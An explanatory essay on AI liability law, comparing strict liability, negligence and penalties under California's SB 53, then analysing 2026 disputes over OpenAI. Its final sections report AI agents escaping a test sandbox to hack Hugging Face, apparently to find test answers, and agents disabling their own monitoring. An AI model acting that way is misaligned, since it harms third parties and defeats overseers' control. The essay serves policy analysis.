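Judges may not accept Weil's classification. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so training them is uncommon for now, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also tend to apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous objects, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous AI capabilities will probably spread to many developers, which would make them harder to describe as uncommon. A legislature could avoid these obstacles by imposing strict liability itself.

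### Punitive damages for near misses

Even strict liability can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system causes a limited injury in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for the injury and for the larger risk it took.

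Weil gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. Compensation would cover the volunteers' injuries, but he thinks it would not account for the danger that a more capable system might have hidden such tendencies until it could do far more damage.

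The method depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a developer can pay at most $5 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, a court can cover the whole risk by adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss. If only ten occur, it would have to add $100 billion each time, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil concedes that punitive damages won't work if near misses are rare. In that case, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do.

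Courts would also have to estimate the cost and likelihood of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil acknowledges this and wants safety researchers to develop methods for it. Existing law also limits punitive damages. They normally require outrageous conduct, such as malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. A near miss that slightly injured one person might therefore support only a small award, however large the risk had been.

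Weil's proposal therefore requires changing the purpose of punitive damages. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, presents the proposal as a plan to modify tort law. The company would pay for the risk it took, regardless of what it knew, so the award would resemble a civil penalty for an unknowing but dangerous violation. But a court could award these damages only if someone was injured and sued.

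### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause without receiving all the benefits. For example, a model could teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim damages. The developer could protect itself by making the model less helpful to everyone, including the many students who would never steal anything.

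The same thing could happen with medical advice. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay whenever someone used its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, so it might make the model refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if answering was unjustified.

Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of the harm. He adds that if developers can't capture enough of the benefit, governments can subsidise the kinds of AI development that help other people. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would keep the subsidy whether or not the model answered, and would still save money by making it refuse. To change that decision, the government would have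 to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which he considers unrealistic.

A more limited rule would impose strict liability only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That would spare the programming teacher, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software might help defenders more than attackers. He argues that a court could distinguish the two only by comparing their risks and benefits, as it would under negligence.

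Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for some egregious malfunctions, though he thinks it would not cover harm from models that a company uses internally or fails to protect from theft.

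His argument about bankruptcy is that a stricter rule can make a company less cautious when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below show the cost of each programme plus the average amount the developer would lose in damages.

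| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's average cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | **$60 million** | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | **$50 million** |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

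Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme. The advanced one costs $40 million more and saves only $25 million, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, the advanced programme is the cheapest choice because it frees the developer from all liability.

The figures also show the limits of his argument. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it prevents an average of $800 million more harm than the advanced one and costs only $150 million more. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. But if courts required it, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, at an average cost of $60 million. Negligence works better here only if the developer would rather pay for the level of safety courts require than risk bankruptcy.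 Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of tort liability deals adequately with harm on this scale.

### The malfunction inference and the incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan wants to correct a practical weakness in negligence. An injured person has to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer has most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. Some independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to their models.

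He would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family could take its case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already draw similar inferences when an accident is the kind that ordinarily results from negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

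A developer could object that even a well-tested model sometimes behaves badly, so one terrible conversation is weak evidence that the company was careless. One reply is that the jury would not have to infer carelessness, and the developer could show it test results and safeguards. Allowing the inference would still burden a careful company, but less than strict liability, which makes the same evidence irrelevant to whether the company owes compensation.

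Ramakrishnan is more worried about a problem that his own approach doesn't solve. A developer that investigates its model's dangers may create the evidence that victims need to sue. That evidence could help prove that the model caused an injury, and it could also show that the company knew of the danger, which might lead to punitive damages. A developer that doesn't investigate avoids creating this evidence. The same problem exists with chemicals and other dangerous products, but he considers it especially troubling in AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

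Strict liability lets a victim receive compensation without evidence of what the company knew, but it also weakens a developer's incentive to keep evidence that its model was used to cause harm. Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or keep the model on its own servers and log how people use it. After a cyberattack, the logs might prove that the attacker used this model, so a developer worried about liability may prefer to publish the weights, even if that is more dangerous. Negligence law gives the developer a reason not to publish, because a court might find that decision careless, but strict liability removes this reason because it applies whether or not the developer was careless.

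### Choi on professional standards

Bryan Choi argues for negligence liability because it makes courts examine how people designed, tested and maintained an AI system. He argues that AI regulation and product liability concentrate on the technology, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm it causes. The negligence approach works only if a court can tell careful work from careless work, and Choi admits that AI developers may never agree on the difference.

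If they don't, he suggests judging them as courts judge doctors. A doctor who follows an established school of practice has normally taken enough care, even if doctors of another school strongly disagree. An AI developer that followed one recognised approach to safety testing would likewise not be negligent merely because others preferred a different one.

The danger of Choi's standard is that a small industry would set its own standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat operators negligent for not carrying working radio receivers, although most tugboats didn't carry them. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Choi's standard might have excused the operators. He replies that it would at least force AI experts to explain their industry's practices in court, and that courts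 could still penalise obviously unacceptable ones.

Choi also argues that strict liability works well only if developers know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Its supporters say that a developer knows best how to prevent harm and will use that knowledge if it has to pay. If developers lack that knowledge, strict liability only discourages them from releasing models. Choi accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for release may want that result.

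### Ball's scepticism

Dean Ball, a policy writer, worries more about liability's effect on innovation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, credits much of the software industry's success to its relative freedom from lawsuits. Software companies disclaim responsibility in the terms users must accept. Courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, and Ball expects AI companies to lose this protection too. He doesn't think they should simply defend the present arrangement, because judges can expand liability without new legislation.

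He considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for protection from lawsuits, or an industry body could define good safety practices and companies that followed them would get the same protection. He also sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, with terms that might be more generous for a florist than for a hospital.

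A reader of the essay objected that contracts don't answer the main question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who never agreed to anything. Ball's proposal does allow for contracts that compensate bystanders. But the developer would also gain protection from lawsuits, so the stranger would depend on terms other people had negotiated.

Ball also thinks liability gives managers only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to put them out of mind. He would add technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. His view of catastrophic risk is therefore closer to Ramakrishnan's than their views on lawsuits might suggest. In 2025 the two co-wrote a paper arguing that a chief task of AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

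Protecting companies that follow good practices would help a developer that ran every recommended test but whose model still misbehaved. It might not help the company that misread its plan, because that company skipped a test. Someone would still have to decide whether a sincere attempt to comply was enough to qualify.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan comes closest to discussing penalties when he suggests how legislatures could counteract the incentive not to look for incidents. A developer that lost a tort suit would pay an extra sum to the victim or the government, either whenever it had failed to discover and disclose the incident or only if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. The first version applies strict liability to that failure, and the second applies a negligence standard.

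Only the stricter version would penalise a company that searched carefully and found nothing, but neither excuses a company merely because it didn't know.

Ramakrishnan also suggests extra payments by developers that don't hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors in some catastrophes. Another of his proposals would penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that at least one comparable developer had adopted, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. A single more careful competitor could then set the standard for everyone, whereas Choi's medical standard would let a developer rely on a respectable minority practice.

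All four proposals apply only after a developer has wrongfully injured someone. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts or officials check their work before anyone gets hurt.

### Condemnation or a charge for a dangerous business

These arguments are mostly about incentives. Strict penalties also raise a moral objection, because it seems unfair to penalise a company that did everything a reasonable person could ask of it.

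Whether it is fair to penalize a careful developer depends largely on whether the penalty expresses blame. In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. People don't usually think badly of a driver who gets a ticket because a meeting ran late. A civil penalty that resembles a ticket likewise takes some of a careful developer's money without condemning it, but if the penalty resembles a criminal sentence, the state is blaming a company that did nothing blameworthy.

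Supporters of strict liability usually describe it as a charge for running a dangerous business. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge reasoned that someone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits can't cover the damage, the public is better off without the machine. On this view, a developer that trains frontier models for profit has no grounds to object to paying for its accidents, because otherwise the victims would bear the cost.

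*Just Strict Liability* defends strict liability as more than a charge. It argues that delegating a task in a way that will inevitably injure a small number of people can be wrong even when it seems reasonable, and it extends the argument to injuries by algorithms. If so, making the company pay doesn't condemn an innocent party, because the company did wrong by delegating the task.

The comparison with a charge fits penalties under SB 53 less well. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. One follows its safety plan, but the plan didn't cover the danger. The other misreads its plan and skips a test. Both would owe the same charge for danger, but only the second failed to follow its plan. The SB 53 penalty is for breaking a promise to the public, and people usually judge broken promises partly by whether someone was at fault.

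A supporter of strict liability could answer that companies choose the promises in their plans, know that employees make mistakes, and can budget for those mistakes. That answer is much weaker when a supplier's undetectable fault caused the breach, because the company could have prevented the breach only by making no promise or staying out of the business.

### Fair notice when standards are unsettled

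A penalty can also be unfair if the company couldn't have worked out what the law required. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency had fined General Electric $25,000 for how it disposed of toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its own unclear rules but set the fine aside because the company lacked fair warning of that interpretation.

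The problem could be common in AI safety. Choi notes that the U.S. government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk refers to a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If experts can't agree on how to measure a danger, a developer may struggle to predict what a court will later consider an adequate assessment of it.

The objection from fair notice is strongest against penalties for broad safety standards. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, for example, gives companies much less guidance than a clear rule such as a 15-day deadline. The objection is fairly weak against a penalty for skipping a test that a company promised in its own plan. The company chose the plan's words and could have defined "new model", so the plan should be clear to it.

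Strict liability for damages largely avoids the problem of companies misinterpreting rules. Weil points out that it gives them no list of requirements to meet, and they know in advance that they will pay for the harm they cause. A strict penalty for breaking a rule is different, because a company has to understand the rule to avoid the penalty. Under such a penalty, it doesn't matter how careful the company was, but the company can still dispute what the rule meant.

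Tort law has a useful compromise between strict liability and fault. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but the American Law Institute's restatement lists several excuses. One applies if the person took reasonable care in trying to comply. Another applies if the breach resulted from the confusing way the law presented its requirements to the public. A penalty law could include similar excuses and still penalize careless companies.

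### Why strict criminal liability is harder to accept

Many people who accept strict liability for damages reject it for crimes. When a careful blaster injures a passer-by, one of two innocent people has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to put it on the one who decided to use dynamite. A criminal court doesn't face that choice, because nobody else goes to prison if it acquits a careful defendant.

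A criminal conviction also declares that the defendant did wrong, which is misleading at best if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. And a defendant can't pass on a prison sentence to others the way a business can pass on the cost of damages through insurance or higher prices. These objections are weaker for companies, which can't go to prison, but a convicted company can still lose its reputation or its government contracts.

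Courts generally require more fault as the consequences become more punitive. A careless person owes compensation, punitive damages usually require at least recklessness, and serious crimes often require knowledge or intent. Civil penalties are hard to place on this scale. Strict liability is fairly easy to defend if the penalty is modest and the judgment doesn't accuse the company of wrongdoing. A penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars, with a public finding that the company endangered lives, would need a stronger justification.

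### What applies to risk without harm

Much of the appeal of strict damages comes from having to choose which of two innocent people bears a loss. That choice doesn't arise when nobody is hurt, as in the skipped-test case. The public spent a week in somewhat greater danger, but a payment to the state doesn't undo that. A strict penalty therefore has to be justified by prevention or by the importance of keeping promises about safety.

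Weil's complaint about courts' narrow focus gives little support to a strict penalty for missing a test, because he thinks courts handle narrow questions well, and whether a company ran a promised test is a narrow question. His complaint better supports a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one New York passed and then removed.

His argument about bankruptcy becomes stronger, because a state can penalise a dangerous breach before it injures anyone. But the penalties have to be large. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer's cheapest choice costs $60 million on average and the comprehensive programme costs $200 million. A penalty for not adopting the programme would have to cost the developer about $140 million on average to make the programme the cheaper choice, which is far more than California's maximum.

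Whether a penalty could lead developers to make their models less useful depends on what triggers it. A developer can avoid a penalty for skipping a test by running the test, without making its model less helpful. If the penalty depended on how dangerous the model was, the developer might restrict useful answers about medicine or computer security, much as it would under strict liability for damages.

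Weil argues that victims who sue for negligence may also be unable to prove that better testing would have prevented their injuries, because nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of an AI model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant's carelessness made that kind of accident more likely. To penalize a simple breach, the state doesn't have to prove that the missing test would have changed anything. But it would have to prove something similar under a law like California's July draft, which raised the penalty only if the violation created the risk.

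Ramakrishnan's warning about investigation applies equally to penalties for risk. Under the July draft, a company that had unknowingly skipped a test and then ran it late could have produced evidence that raised its own maximum penalty tenfold. A penalty based on danger gives companies a reason not to measure the danger, unless the law also penalises failure to measure it or rewards companies that report what they find.

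His malfunction inference could also be adapted. A dangerous test result doesn't show that anyone was careless, since a model can be dangerous while working as designed. But a company that breaks its own plan has usually been careless, so a court could presume carelessness from the breach and let the company prove otherwise, much as under California's air-pollution law. The company that received the wrong results from its supplier could show that no reasonable check would have caught the fault. The company that misread "new model" would have to justify not reading the next page.

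## Two disputes over what OpenAI knew

In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required, a mistake much like the one in the skipped-test case. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California sued OpenAI in November. Both disputes depend partly on what OpenAI knew, and no court is known to have ruled on either.

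### What OpenAI's plan required

OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and requires more safeguards at higher levels. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity.

The plan includes safeguards against customers who misuse a model and safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives staff or hides its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind, and The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone made them compulsory. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work for long periods without human direction.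 OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it was clarifying what it had meant.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, and that the company couldn't show the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

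OpenAI told Fortune magazine that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The critics and OpenAI had clashed before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI had subpoenaed both Calvin and The Midas Project for their communications with lawmakers and others. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk. That history is a reason to be wary of both sides' motives, but it doesn't affect what the plan means.

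### Whether a sincere misreading is unknowing

If the critics are right about the plan and OpenAI sincerely read it differently, the violation was unknowing in the ordinary sense. California's July 2025 draft would have capped the penalty at $10,000 if the release created no material risk to people, and at $100,000 if it did. The enacted law allows a penalty of up to $1 million and has no exception for honest misreadings of a plan.

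However, OpenAI is in a weaker position than the team that never doubted its reading of "new model". OpenAI's safety report discussed the ambiguity, so the company had noticed it by the day of the release. A company that sees two possible readings and acts on the more convenient one takes a risk it knows about. If its staff thought the stricter reading was probably correct, a court could call the violation reckless or even knowing.

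The outcome could depend on which doctrine of corporate knowledge a court applied. Under the approach in the acid-shipment case, the violation would be knowing whatever OpenAI thought its plan meant, because the company knew that it had rated the model High and had not applied the safeguards. Under *SuperValu*, a court would ask what OpenAI's staff actually believed, so an internal message such as "we'd better not read it that way" could decide the case.

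Some public evidence suggests that OpenAI acted in good faith. The company explained its reading when it released the model, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to hide a breach. It also wrote the plan, so it knows better than anyone what it meant to promise. But SB 53 makes companies publish their plans so that outsiders can hold them to what they wrote, and outsiders can't check an unwritten intention. The law also lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could easily have removed the doubt this way, so if it did misread the plan, the mistake looks careless.

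OpenAI could also have read the plan correctly but misjudged the model. If GPT-5.3-Codex did have long-range autonomy, the plan required the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's mistake would then be factual, and better tests might have prevented it, but rewriting the plan would not have. If OpenAI used the best tests available, the violation would be close to blameless.

### The attack on Hugging Face

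The second dispute began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their abilities accurately. It confined the models to an isolated part of its network, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. The models had been told to hack, but not to leave OpenAI's network or attack another company.

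*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, by the California Attorney General's Office, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

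### Whether the attack broke SB 53

The escape did not necessarily breach any duty under SB 53, even though the act seems meant for cases where an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks a third party.

KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, for two reasons. The first is that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt. This is broadly right, although the act also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

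KQED's other reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is less certain. The exclusion applies only to the category for models that deceive their developers to subvert controls or monitoring, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, arguably not to make the models subvert OpenAI's own controls. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the state would have to show that the models used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking through a technical barrier isn't obviously deception, so KQED's conclusion is probably right even if this reason is wrong.

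A later disclosure may fit that category better. According to the Associated Press, the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this if agents did it deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

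The duty to follow the plan could matter more for the Hugging Face attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, says California alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If the plan promised such monitoring during internal tests and OpenAI ran the tests without it, OpenAI broke SB 53 however the agents behaved. The attack could have happened without a breach of this duty if the plan left monitoring to the company's judgement.

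California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. SB 53's duty of truthfulness would cover that statement only if it concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the plan, and would exempt it if it was honest and reasonable. The statement would be hard to call reasonable if OpenAI made it without checking whether anyone was watching the agents.

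### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim. The main allegations in the press coverage are that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, and neither depends on SB 53.

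*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's press release announcing the suit, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But the state doesn't have to prove that a company knowingly broke the Unfair Competition Law. A judge considers wilfulness, among other factors, when setting the penalty. On this point, the law resembles SB 53 if "severity" includes blame.

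Knowledge may matter more to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI could argue that the state must likewise prove the company knew of the hazard it was creating. The state would reply that it has alleged that OpenAI knew.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

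The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. But the court might instead count each misleading statement, or each time one reached a consumer, which could make the total far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 a violation.

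### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. These similar accidents help OpenAI's defence more if the other labs identified the problem after July. Earlier discoveries would make it harder for OpenAI to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

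The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the state's investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. In its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state dismisses OpenAI's answers as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

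News reports up to 22 November mention no court filing by OpenAI in response. That day, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What OpenAI could have known

"Knowingly" could mean that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, that it knew its safeguards were weak, or that it knew an attack was under way. The evidence for each is different.

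California's case is strongest on whether OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with the filters off, so it must have expected some of them to be good at hacking. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state noted OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one concern while working there had been what would happen when models could hack through the infrastructure they were using.

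But knowing that a model is dangerous is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. Any company that tests a model for hacking ability suspects that it may have it, and the public is safer if companies run such tests. If that suspicion were enough for a violation to count as knowing, a developer could reduce its penalty by not testing.

The main factual dispute may be whether OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak. The state alleges that the company kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If managers saw that evidence and carried on, they were at least reckless. If the evidence was only in logs that nobody read, the company was careless, and the state would need one of the substitutes for actual knowledge.

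The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI noticed the signs, because a company can ignore only what it has noticed. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is closer to an accusation of negligence, because a careless company may fail to foresee what a careful one would.

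The timing of the evidence will matter. According to Myrow, the state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. If staff learned of this before the July test, they had a clear warning about OpenAI's safeguards. If they found out later, the incident shows only that monitoring was already poor. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. That would be strong evidence of knowledge if the researchers had said so before the attack. The October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but it would make it harder for the company to plead ignorance after a later incident.

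The idea that OpenAI knew an attack was under way has the least support. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In the introduction to its complaint, California does not accuse the company of lying about this, but cites the delay as evidence of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. The delay supports both OpenAI's claim that it didn't know and California's claim that it was careless.

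OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could resolve these questions. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Myrow warned that the public may not see that account if the parties settle before trial.

### The attack under the July draft

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 never became law, but it shows how much the penalty could have depended on what OpenAI knew. The table assumes that the plan required continuous monitoring during tests and that OpenAI did not provide it. Neither assumption has been established.

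| Hypothetical version of the facts | Type of violation | Maximum without material risk to people | Maximum with material risk to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers knew that the models could hack, but believed the promised monitoring was running | Unknowing | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Engineers knew that monitoring was weak, but nobody realised that the plan promised more | Probably unknowing, unless knowledge of the facts is enough | $10,000, or $100,000 if knowing | $100,000, or $1 million if knowing |
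| Managers knew that the plan promised monitoring and ran the test without it | Knowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Staff saw the attack and let it continue, knowing that the plan told them to stop it | Knowing | $100,000 | $1 million |

Under the draft, the maximum depended only on whether the company knew of the breach, so the last two rows have the same maximum even though letting a live attack continue is much worse than starting a test without monitoring. Under the enacted law, the maximum is $1 million in every row, and the judge can treat the violations differently when assessing severity.

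It is also unclear which of the two maximums would apply in each row, because the violation itself had to create the risk. The agents broke into a software platform and are not known to have put anyone in physical danger. California could argue that agents capable of this could also have attacked a hospital or a power grid, and that monitoring would have stopped them sooner. The argument would be stronger if the agents had tried to enter such a system, or if only luck had kept them out.

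The number of violations could again change the penalty more than knowledge does. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 80 losses of control was a separate and dangerous violation. The July draft would have capped the total penalty at $8 million if all were unknowing and at $791 million if all were knowing, because each knowing violation after the first could cost $10 million. The enacted law would cap the total at $80 million either way. But a loss of control isn't automatically a violation, and many of the 80 may have broken no duty in SB 53.

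### OpenAI's proposal on monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI called for amending SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing. A developer's duty to monitor its tests now depends largely on what it promises in its plan. Under a general requirement, running a test without monitoring would be a violation even if the agents never left their isolated environment.

The change would also make it harder for companies to claim that they didn't know. A developer may not know that its agents have escaped, but it should know whether it has set up a system to monitor them. If it runs a test without one, the state could prove a knowing violation from the company's own records, without showing that anyone foresaw an attack. The remaining unknowing violations would mostly be cases where the monitoring failed or staff misunderstood what the law required them to monitor.

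Monitoring would create new disputes over what a company knew, such as whether it knew the contents of a warning that nobody read. A useful rule would therefore require someone to review serious alerts within a set time and to stop the test if necessary. Otherwise, a developer could meet the duty to monitor and still first learn of an attack from the victim.

The rule would also have to deal with agents that switch off their own monitoring. A developer might sincerely believe that monitoring was still running after its agents had disabled it. It would be fair to ask whether the developer had a separate way of checking, because by October OpenAI had publicly reported that its own agents could disable their monitoring. After that report, a developer that relied on monitoring its agents could disable would find it hard to call the failure blameless.
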